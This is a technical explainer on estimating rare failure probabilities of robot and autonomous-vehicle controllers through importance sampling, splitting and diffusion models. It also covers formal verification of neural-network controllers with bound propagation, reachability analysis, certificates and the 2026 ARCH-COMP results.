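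Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, set each level so that about half of the rollouts reach it, so a failure probability of one in a million takes 20 levels. To change a disturbance $x_0$, they draw a fresh one, $x_1$, and move along the ellipse

$$x_0 \cos\theta + x_1 \sin\theta.$$

This mixing preserves the original distribution when the disturbances are Gaussian and centred at zero. For a robot with linear dynamics, a formula gives the angles $\theta$ that keep the rollout below the level. For other robots, the program runs the simulator at several angles and fits a curve to the margins. Scher and colleagues assume that the margin changes continuously with the disturbance. This assumption fails when a foot either clears a step or catches it. Splitting in general needs a graded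 margin.

Neural bridge sampling replaces the hard levels with gradual ones. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give each disturbance a density proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{-\beta \max(m(x),\, 0)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this distribution is $p$. As $\beta$ grows, successful rollouts lose density according to their margin, and the distribution approaches the ideal $q$. The program raises $\beta$ in stages and uses the gradient of the margin to move its samples. At each stage it estimates the ratio of the new total density to the old by comparing both neighbouring distributions with a "bridge" distribution between them. The comparison is accurate only if the two neighbouring distributions overlap well, so a neural network first reshapes each to resemble a standard Gaussian. Multiplying the ratios from all the stages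 gives the failure probability.

If the samples spread properly at each stage, the number of simulator calls needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square of $\log P_{\text{fail}}$. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million would then take about four times as many calls as estimating one in a thousand, whereas plain testing would need 1,000 times as many. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, allowing every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the typical relative error over ten repetitions, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

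| Task | Failure probability | Plain testing | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusts, first design | 1 in 43,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Landing a rocket in gusts, second design | 1 in 4,200 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 1 in 62,500 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing by camera, first controller | about 1 in 40,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
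| Racing by camera, second controller | about 1 in 105,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the first rocket, plain testing would need about 4.3 million rollouts to match the 10% error, at least 40 times the budget. The rocket's disturbance was a sequence of wind gusts described by 100 numbers. On the hill, splitting did worse than plain testing because the failure region was so irregular that splitting's samples spread poorly. The racing errors measure only how much the estimates varied between repetitions, since even 2 million plain rollouts were too few to establish the true probabilities. The racing simulator supplied no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a statistical model fitted to earlier rollouts.

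### Sampling around a learned adversary

Adaptive stress testing already trains an adversary to cause likely failures, and Lipkis and Agogino used such an adversary to build $q$. At each step, their program takes the disturbance the adversary would choose and adds ordinary noise to it. In 5% of steps it leaves out the adversary's contribution. As a result, $q$ is never less than a twentieth of $p$ at any step, and no single ratio can exceed 20. The product can still reach $20^{10}$, about 10 trillion, over ten steps. (If the program left the adversary out of 5% of whole rollouts instead, the entire weight would stay below 20.)

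The test problem was deliberately simple. An aircraft drifts toward a runway in gusty wind for ten steps without correcting its course, and it fails if it arrives too far to either side. The exact failure probability is known to be $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training rollouts and 10 million further ones, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain testing would need about 21 trillion rollouts, around two million times as many, for a standard error that small.

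A controller that reacts to the wind would be a harder case. Lipkis and Agogino report that a partly trained adversary consistently produces estimates that are too low, and that accuracy suffers on long tasks. In slides presented in May 2023, they describe using the adversary to guide a sampler that changes failures step by step, as splitting does. This avoids the unstable weights. They also report in the slides that an adversary caused a failure in 97% of attempts against a collision avoidance system for small drones. That figure measures the adversary's strength, not a failure probability.

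Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2023, addresses both long tasks and Liu and Feng's curse of rarity. It trains the behaviour of the traffic around an autonomous vehicle. As *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes it, the program starts from critical situations, deletes the uncritical states from each recording and joins the rest. The learning signal from the crash at the end then reaches the moments that led to it without passing through hundreds of ordinary steps.

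Restricting the changes to critical moments also limits how widely the weights vary. If the test doesn't change the other drivers' behaviour at the remaining steps, $p$ and $q$ are equal there and the ratio is 1. With half-standard-deviation shifts at 5 steps instead of 500, irrelevant shifts increase the average squared weight by a factor of at most 3.5, rather than $10^{54}$. However, the program needs a way to recognise critical states, and if it wrongly deletes one, it can't learn from what happened there.

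### When the sampler misses a failure region

An unsuitable $q$ often produces wildly varying weights, which the tester can notice. It is more dangerous when $q$ covers one part of the failure region and misses another, because the tester may see no sign of a problem. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate can then be far too low while its measured error stays small.

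Suppose the robot in the one-dimensional example fails above 5 and also below −4.5. The second region is more likely, and the total failure probability is $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. A tester who knows only about the first region centres $q$ at 5. A draw then has about a one in $10^{21}$ chance of landing below −4.5. After 10,000 draws, the tester reports $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with a relative error of 2.4%, although the true value is 13 times higher. The estimate is still correct on average, because a draw from the missed region would have a weight of over $10^{15}$, but in practice no such draw will occur.

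Robot tests can easily run into this problem. For example, a $q$ built around only the leftward pushes in Shi and colleagues' experiment would leave the rightward falls out of the estimate.

Arief and colleagues measured the effect on a two-dimensional problem whose failure region has two separate likeliest points. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet their reported relative error was below 5% in most cases. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with a mixture of two Gaussians was accurate, but choosing two Gaussians requires knowing, or guessing, how many such points there are.

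The highway results of O'Kelly and colleagues may contain a milder version of this error. In seven of eight comparisons, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one. But several of the gaps lie within the statistical error, and estimates for different thresholds share rollouts, so this pattern is only a reason for suspicion.

A moderate amount of plain testing can expose some missed regions. In the example with two regions, the tester would expect about one failure from 3 million plain rollouts, but about 11 would occur. Lipkis and Agogino similarly suggest using plain testing to set an independent upper bound on the failure probability, even if it finds no failures. This check stops working when failures in the missed region are too rare for plain testing to find, which is when importance sampling is most needed.

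Arief and colleagues try to avoid underestimating the failure probability by estimating an upper bound on it instead. They assume that making a failing disturbance larger in any coordinate never makes it safe. Under this assumption, if a rollout succeeds, every disturbance that is no larger in any coordinate is also safe. The program treats all disturbances it has not shown to be safe as possible failures. A neural network simplifies the boundary of this region without excluding any true failures. An optimiser finds all of the region's locally most likely points, and the program samples around each one.

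The resulting estimate can be too high, but it can't be too low except through a controlled sampling error. The number of rollouts needed grows only with a power of $\log(1/P_{\text{fail}})$, which Arief and colleagues call an efficiency certificate. They tried the method on a car following another whose driver accelerates and brakes at random, with 15 random numbers per rollout. They report that checking whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain testing.

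The guarantee assumes that if a disturbance causes a failure, a larger one will too. This is plausible when the disturbance is a car braking in front of another. A walking robot can easily violate the assumption, because a stronger push may trigger a recovery step that a weaker one doesn't. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to such systems.

### Generative models of failures

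Recent work replaces the Gaussians in $q$ with diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into samples step by step and can represent many separate failure regions. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained such models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at an intersection. Each disturbance is a sequence of 23 sensor errors with four numbers each. Training resembles the cross-entropy method. The model generates error sequences, the simulator measures how close the two cars came, and the model trains on the tenth of the sequences that brought the cars closest.

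To check the results, Wang and colleagues ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. When the other car entered from the same road as the car under test, 707 million rollouts produced 1,028 crashes, or about one in 700,000. In that scenario, 21% of the diffusion model's samples caused a crash, while none of the samples from the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian did.

The three weeks of simulation also made it possible to measure each method's coverage, meaning how much of the true variety of crashes it reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The diffusion models scored between 0.78 and 0.90 in three scenarios but only 0.43 in the fourth. When the other car came from the north, the cross-entropy method caused crashes in 1.3% of samples, compared with 0.5% for the diffusion model, but its coverage was 0.48, compared with 0.90. For estimating a probability, the diffusion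 model would be the safer choice there, even though it caused fewer crashes. Nobody could make this comparison for a one-in-a-billion failure, because there would be no large set of true failures to compare with.

Wang and colleagues do not estimate a failure probability from their samples. That would require the density $q(x)$ of each sample, which a diffusion model does not supply directly. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used the same kind of intersection and first tried a single model for all four directions. Because the training data were unbalanced, that model missed crashes with cars from some of the roads, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction. They could do this because they knew the four directions beforehand, whereas a tester looking for unknown failures has no such list to work from.

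Two papers from 2026 connect diffusion models more closely to importance sampling. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) considers failures that require both a rare situation and a rare outcome within it. If one walk in 1,000 crosses a wet slope and the robot falls on one wet slope in 1,000, the failure probability is one in a million. The method multiplies the model's probability density by an exponential of a score, so high-scoring tests become more common. The paper proves that this raises the failure rate exactly when the average of that exponential is higher for failures than for successes, so a misleading score can make failures even rarer.

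*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) estimates the probabilities of rare events. Its method guides a population of weighted samples toward a rare event while a diffusion model generates them, and keeps track of their weights. For events with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, it was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling on a climate model, where the whole simulator was a diffusion model. For a robot, the same approach would give the failure probability inside a learned model of the world, so the estimate would be only as good as that model's representation of how often rare events happen.

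## How does formal verification cover every case at once?

All the methods described so far run the simulator on one disturbance sequence at a time. A formal verifier instead calculates with sets, and computes limits that no rollout within a stated range of states and disturbances can exceed.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a much simpler robot than the quadruped. Suppose a delivery robot follows a painted line down a corridor, and $x$ is its distance in metres to the right of the line (negative if it is on the left). At each step, the controller reads $x$ and returns a sideways correction $u$ and a braking level $b$. It is a neural network with two hidden neurons:

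$$a_1 = \max(x, 0), \quad a_2 = \max(-x, 0), \quad u = 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_1, \quad b = a_1 + a_2.$$

The ReLU function, $\max(\cdot, 0)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This network computes $u = -0.5x$ and $b = |x|$, so the robot halves its distance from the line at each step and brakes harder the further away it is. Nobody could read such formulas off the weights of a realistic network, so the verifier has to work through its neurons.

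### Bounding the output of a network

Suppose the robot can start anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the two ends of this range through the network layer by layer. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ each lie between $0$ and $1$. The correction $u$ then lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and the braking level $b$ between $0$ and $2$. These bounds hold for all the infinitely many starting positions in the range, and finding them takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019).

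The range for $u$ is exact, but the one for $b$ is twice as wide as it should be. Braking could reach 2 only if both neurons equaled 1, which would require the robot to be on both sides of the line at once. If the specification limits braking to 1.5, interval propagation can't prove that the controller meets it. In a deep network, these errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

CROWN, a method introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids much of this error by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. If the input $y$ of a ReLU can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $h$, then

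$$\alpha y \;\le\; \max(y, 0) \;\le\; \frac{h}{h - l}\,(y - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely. If $y$ can't change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation. In the example, the upper lines are $a_1 \le 0.5x + 0.5$ and $a_2 \le -0.5x + 0.5$. Adding them gives $b \le 1$, because the terms in $x$ cancel. This bound equals the true maximum of $b$ and proves that braking stays below 1.5.

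For larger networks, CROWN works backward from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron raises the output and with its lower line if the neuron reduces it. As *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) explains, a weighted sum of linear bounds is another linear bound, so the calculation needs no optimisation solver. The result is a linear function of the network's inputs, whose maximum over a range is easy to calculate.

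The choice of $\alpha$ can matter a lot. For the sideways correction, CROWN gives

$$u \;\le\; 0.5\,(-0.5x + 0.5) - 0.5\,\alpha x,$$

which is largest at $x = -1$, where it equals $0.5 + 0.5\alpha$. The original rule, as *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) describes it, sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $h$ is at least as large as $-l$, and otherwise to 0. Here it sets $\alpha = 1$, so the bound on $u$ is 1, twice the true maximum and worse than the one from plain intervals. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is exactly 0.5. Later versions therefore adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound for the question at hand, according to *Beta-CROWN* (2021).

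### Splitting into cases

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. In the corridor example, it can treat $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$ separately. In the first case $a_1 = x$ and $a_2 = 0$, and in the second $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = -x$. Both ReLUs are straight lines in each case, so the bounds are exact.

Branch and bound applies this idea to larger networks. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and creates one case for each sign. It calculates bounds for each case, drops the cases where the bounds prove the specification, and splits the others again. It can also evaluate the network on particular inputs during the search, and if one violates the specification, the search ends with a real counterexample.

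Once a case fixes the sign of every ReLU input, the network is linear within that case and the verifier can check it exactly. Given enough time, branch and bound is therefore complete for questions about one evaluation of a ReLU network. However, 40 undecided neurons allow about a trillion combinations. Tight bounds can eliminate many of them together. *Beta-CROWN* tightens the bounds by including the condition that defines each case, such as $x \ge 0$, in the bound calculation. Without that condition, the bounds would also have to cover inputs outside the case.

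### The closed loop and the dependency problem

To bound where the robot could be ten steps later, the verifier has to do more than bound one correction. It bounds the actions the controller could take from any state in the current set, uses those to bound the robot's next states, and repeats this for each step.

In the corridor, the next position is $x' = x + u$. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, interval arithmetic puts $x'$ in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. But the robot could reach 1.5 only by starting at 1 and moving right by 0.5, and the controller always moves it left from 1. Both input ranges were exact, so the whole error comes from treating $x$ and $u$ as independent. This is called the dependency problem.

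The same mistake multiplies the interval by 1.5 at every step. After ten steps, the verifier can guarantee only that the robot is within 58 metres of the line, when it is actually within a millimetre. This also happens with real tools. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) used a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) to test a tool that propagates intervals. The tool returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of trials.

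The solution is to keep track of where each range came from. Let $z_1$ be an unknown number between $-1$ and 1, and write the starting position as $x = z_1$. If the verifier knows that $u = -0.5x$, it can write $u = -0.5z_1$, and the next position is

$$x' = z_1 - 0.5z_1 = 0.5z_1.$$

After ten steps, the position is about $0.001z_1$, which is correct. The symbol $z_1$ has the same value wherever it appears, so the calculation preserves the dependence between position and correction.

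With several state variables, a set written in this way is a zonotope. It has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators, and contains every point of the form

$$c + z_1 g_1 + z_2 g_2 + \dots + z_p g_p, \qquad -1 \le z_i \le 1.$$

A neural network is rarely as simple as the formula $u = -0.5x$, but the verifier can use CROWN's lines instead. With $\alpha = 0.5$ for both neurons, the correction lies between $-0.5x - 0.25$ and $-0.5x + 0.25$. The verifier writes the correction as $-0.5x + 0.25z_2$, where the new symbol $z_2$ represents the uncertainty about the network. The next position is then $0.5z_1 + 0.25z_2$, which lies within 0.75 of the line. The table shows the largest distance from the line that each method allows, in metres.

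| Method | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for position and correction | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| CROWN lines with shared symbols | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| The same, with the starting range split at zero | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Shen and Chou use the same construction. They require CROWN's upper and lower lines to have equal slopes, so the controller's output has the same symbolic form as the robot's state. Some earlier tools converted the state to plain intervals before passing it to the network, which discarded the dependence at every control step. In their experiments, Shen and Chou also found that splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the calculated reachable set by 70% and increased the running time on a graphics processor from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

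### Curved motion and long rollouts

The corridor robot moves in discrete steps and its equation is linear. Most robots follow nonlinear differential equations, and they can hit something between two control steps even if they are safe at both. The verifier therefore also has to cover all the time between steps, which it does with a chain of sets called a flowpipe.

Taylor models are a common way to build one. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. For example, if a robot's heading $\theta$ is within 0.5 radians of straight ahead, its sideways speed depends on

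$$\sin\theta \in \theta - \frac{\theta^3}{6} + [-0.0003,\ 0.0003].$$

To cover a stretch of motion, the verifier calculates a polynomial in time and the starting state, and guesses an interval for its error. The polynomial preserves the dependence on $\theta$, and only the tiny error becomes an independent interval. To check the guess, the verifier substitutes the polynomial and the interval into the equations of motion and integrates. If the resulting error fits inside the guessed interval, the guess is valid for every starting state in the set. Otherwise, the verifier enlarges the interval and tries again.

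Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) combined the two representations in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems*, using Taylor models for the robot's motion and zonotopes for the network. Their algorithm acts only at the interface between the two, so developers can replace either part with a better method.

Sets also become more complicated as a rollout gets longer, because each step with new uncertainty adds symbols. To limit the computation, verifiers regularly replace the current set with a simpler one that contains it. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, explain that for linear systems this makes the amount of computation grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. But every replacement adds states the robot can't reach, and later steps carry them forward, which is known as the wrapping effect.

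A verifier that can store only upright boxes can greatly overestimate the possible states of a swinging load. On a plot of the load's angle against its speed, in suitable units, the swing might rotate every point by 45 degrees per step. A square of possible states then becomes a diamond after one step, and the verifier has to put an upright square around it that is 1.41 times as wide as the original. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. A zonotope can represent the rotated square exactly, so error arises only when the verifier has to simplify the zonotope.

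### Safe, unsafe or unknown

Suppose the corridor's walls are 1.3 metres from the line on each side. A verifier that uses CROWN's lines calculates that the robot stays within 1 metre of the line at the start and within 0.75 metres after one step, and its sets keep shrinking. None of these sets touches a wall, so the verifier reports that every starting position in the range is safe.

With separate intervals, the set after one step is $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which overlaps both walls, but only at positions that the robot never reaches. The verdict is therefore "unknown", and the engineer can try tighter bounds or more splitting. A verdict of "unsafe" needs stronger evidence, usually a rollout that actually hits the wall. (If the entire over-approximation lay inside the wall, that would also be enough, since the robot has to be somewhere in the set.)

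Sampled rollouts have the opposite bias, because they visit only reachable states but miss some of them. Shen and Chou compared the two methods on a simulated arm with ten joints. Along one axis, the certified range of positions for the tip of the arm was 75% wider than the range found with 100,000 samples. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced the difference to 53%. The true range lies between the sampled and certified ones, so neither calculation could show whether the arm would hit an obstacle in the gap.

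### Certificates

A verifier can also prove safety without calculating where the robot goes. A barrier function $B$ assigns a number to every state so that the boundary between negative and positive values separates the robot from danger. In discrete time, it is enough to satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state
- if $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(x') \le 0$ for every next state $x'$ that a permitted disturbance could cause.

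The robot starts where $B$ is zero or negative, and no step can take it from there to a state where $B$ is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The last condition concerns only one step, but the conclusion holds for rollouts of any length. A reachable-set calculation usually covers only the number of steps the engineer chose.

Suppose people push the corridor robot sideways by up to 0.6 metres per step, so that $x' = 0.5x + w$ with $w$ between $-0.6$ and $0.6$. The function $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ meets the first two conditions, since the robot starts within 1 metre of the line and the walls are 1.3 metres away. But from $x = 1$, a push of 0.6 moves the robot to 1.1, where $B$ is positive. The function $B(x) = x^2 - 1.44$ works. From any position within 1.2 metres of the line, the robot's next position is at most $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ metres from the line, so the robot never reaches a wall.

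Barrier functions suit safety properties, while a Lyapunov function can prove that a robot settles at a target. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. Without pushes, $V(x) = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function for the corridor robot because each step reduces $V$ to a quarter of its previous value. With pushes of 0.6 metres, the robot doesn't settle on the line, so no Lyapunov function can show that it does.

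For realistic robots, these functions are hard to write by hand, so researchers often train a neural network to act as one. Training checks the conditions at a finite set of sampled states and penalises the network wherever it violates one. Manganaris and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere. In the corridor example, if the training data included no pushes above 0.5 metres, $x^2 - 1$ would show no violation, because the largest next position would be exactly 1 metre.

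A learned certificate therefore becomes a proof only after a separate check. One option is to use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic formulas, to search for a state and disturbance that break one of the conditions. If the solver proves that there are none, the certificate is valid. If it finds a counterexample, such as $x = 1$ with a push of 0.6, the training program adds it to the data and retrains the certificate, an approach called counterexample-guided synthesis. The loop may never find a valid certificate, even for a safe robot, if the chosen type of network can't represent one.

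### The worst disturbance from every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the most damage a disturbance could do. The method comes from game theory and treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents, with the controller maximizing the margin and the disturbance minimizing it. When engineers verify an existing controller, its responses are already fixed, so only the disturbance can vary.

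The calculation works backward from the end of the rollout. Let $V_k(x)$ be the smallest margin that any disturbance could force in the next $k$ steps, starting from $x$. This is called the value function. In the corridor, the margin at any moment is the distance to the nearer wall. If pushes can now reach 0.7 metres, then

$$V_0(x) = 1.3 - |x|, \qquad V_k(x) = \min\left( 1.3 - |x|,\ \min_{|w| \le 0.7} V_{k-1}(0.5x + w) \right).$$

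The smallest margin occurs either now or later, so the formula takes the lower of the current margin and the smallest later one. For a robot on the line, the value is 0.6 metres with one step to go, 0.25 with two and 0.075 with three. With four, it is $-0.0125$, so some sequence of four pushes makes the robot hit a wall.

The value function also gives that sequence. At each step, the worst push is the one that leads to the lowest value at the next step. Starting from the line, the worst sequence is four pushes of 0.7 metres in the same direction, which move the robot to 0.7, 1.05, 1.225 and finally 1.3125 metres. Falsification searches for such a sequence from one starting state at a time, while the value function gives the worst one from every state. A positive value proves that no disturbance causes a failure from that state.

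In continuous time, the backward recursion becomes a partial differential equation. The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which the value rises fastest, so the worst disturbance $d$ at each moment is the one that moves the state most strongly the other way:

$$d^* = \arg\min_d\ \nabla V(x, t) \cdot f(x, d),$$

where $f$ is the rate of change of the state under the controller. A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A strict proof also has to allow for the numerical error of the grid.

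In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller steers. The researchers treated errors in these estimates as the disturbance. With three state variables and a grid of about a million points, each value function took at most two seconds to calculate.

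The proof assumes that the network's errors stay within limits, which are set wide enough to include a chosen share of the errors measured on test images. For limits that include up to 99.68% of those errors, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. The proof covers the worst possible sequence of errors within the limits but does not cover larger errors, so 99.68% is not the probability that the aircraft is safe.

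The original controller was no longer safe with slightly wider limits, and Lin and colleagues looked for safe controller settings. The worst-case error sequences also showed why other settings failed. One controller reacted so strongly to a wrong position estimate that it steered off the runway. Another relied too much on its estimated heading and drifted off the runway while the estimate showed the aircraft as aligned.

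Some controllers are too complicated for the verifier to calculate the worst disturbance exactly. Lin and colleagues faced this problem with a neural network that steers a rover around obstacles. They used α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound, to find the range of actions the network could take at each state. They then let the opponent choose any action in that range. This keeps the method sound, but the range includes some actions that the controller would never take. A negative value therefore no longer proves that a real failure exists.

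In a simplified version of this experiment, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, here simplified to boxes at every step. The region NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for half-second rollouts and 3.2 times as large for 2.5-second rollouts. They attribute the growth to the wrapping effect.

### Failures that random sampling misses

The corridor robot hits a wall only if all four pushes go the same way and their combined effect is within about 1% of the maximum. If a tester drew each push uniformly at random between $-0.7$ and 0.7 metres, the robot would hit a wall about once in 30 million rollouts. The backward calculation finds the collision in four steps, and it would take no longer if the failure were a thousand times rarer.

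Lin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the rover, with a controller simple enough for an exact calculation. The rover drives in the dark, and the possible error in its estimated position grows by 10 centimetres per second. They simulated 10,000 rollouts from each grid state, with random errors, and recorded the lowest margin. Sampling missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision. The estimates had stabilised after a tenth of the rollouts, so a tester might have mistaken them for the true limits.

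None of these calculations uses a probability distribution, so a verifier classifies the corridor robot as unsafe because of one sequence of four pushes, even if that sequence never happens in practice.

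## How large a robot and controller can be verified today?

The corridor robot has one state variable and a controller with two neurons. The standard test problems for verification tools have up to 12 state variables and controllers with up to a thousand neurons. The tools still leave some of these problems undecided, for several reasons.

### Where the cost comes from

Analysing the network exactly takes a lot of computation, even when the analysis covers only one evaluation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that neural network verification is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether any input in a stated set makes the network violate its specification. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one evaluation, but no known method can quickly decide in every case whether there is a counterexample, and most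 computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The difficulty arises because ReLU neurons can compute logic. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then $\max(x + y - 1, 0)$ is 1 only when both are true, and $1 - x$ turns true into false. A network of such neurons can represent any formula built from "and" and "not". Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this, but the expression

$$x - \max(2x - 1, 0)$$

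is zero only at the two ends of that range, so the specification can exclude everything in between. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore also decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

NP-completeness concerns exact answers in the worst case. CROWN's bounds are fast to compute because they don't have to be exact, and many practical networks are easier than the worst case. But the closed loop makes exact analysis harder. In one of the navigation problems below, a network of 128 ReLU neurons runs 30 times per rollout, so an exact analysis might have to determine the signs of 3,840 neuron inputs.

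Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. Cutting every range in half produces 64 pieces for six variables and 69 billion for the walking robot's 36 starting values. That count excludes the 1,000 components of the forces that push the robot during the rollout.

Grids for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grow in the same way. Lin and colleagues' calculation for the taxiing aircraft used three state variables, with about 100 grid points for each. At the same resolution and computing speed, six variables would take 23 days and twelve would take 63 billion years.

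A neural network can replace the grid. *DeepReach*, by Bansal and Tomlin (2021), trains a network to approximate the value function by sampling states and times and penalising the network wherever it violates the differential equation. The computation required then depends on the size of the network and the length of training. Manganaris and colleagues count such approximations among the most scalable approaches to verification, but they expect further progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees. As with learned certificates, the network's values are not proof until a separate check has bounded their error.

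Long tasks are hard to verify because over-approximation builds up from one control step to the next. If the errors widened the computed set of reachable states by 2% per step, it would be 2.7 times too wide after 50 steps and about 20,000 times too wide after 500. The set stays small only if the controller brings nearby states together faster than the errors widen it.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for verification tools. In 2026, its category for neural network controllers had 12 problems and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues describe the controllers as fairly simple, since none has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. Tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, but in this category they also have to track the robot's motion.

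The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that the controller met its specification in seven cases. All three tools ran on the same server.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a braking car | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, controller trained for robustness | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
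| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | smaller starting set only (227 s) | undecided | no result |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. The pole-balancing system has only four, but its controller, like the walking robot's, acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA could prove the system's specification only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original volume of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps cause the difficulty.

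In the quadrotor problem, a drone has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. It can start up to 0.4 metres from the origin along each axis, moving at up to 0.4 metres per second in each direction. It starts level and without rotating, so only six of its 12 state variables are uncertain. Nothing disturbs it in flight. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

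CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, even though it checked them in parallel. JuliaReach could neither prove nor disprove the specification, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded only when its developers shrank the six ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004. This made each range 100 times narrower and the volume $100^6$, or a trillion, times smaller. Covering the original set with boxes of that size, at ten seconds each, would take about 300,000 years on one machine.

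CORA's advantage may come from its polynomial zonotopes, sets that can have curved boundaries because their points are polynomial functions of the unknown symbols. But no tool was best on every problem. CORA could not decide the double pendulum problem, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both solved by splitting the starting set. The times in the table don't include the work the teams did to choose splits and settings for individual problems.

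Nobody solved the docking problem. A spacecraft approaches another one for 40 seconds and has to keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

$$\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054 \sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2},$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are its position in metres and $v_x$ and $v_y$ its velocity in metres per second. The simulations looked safe, but CORA's reachable set grew enormously over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit.

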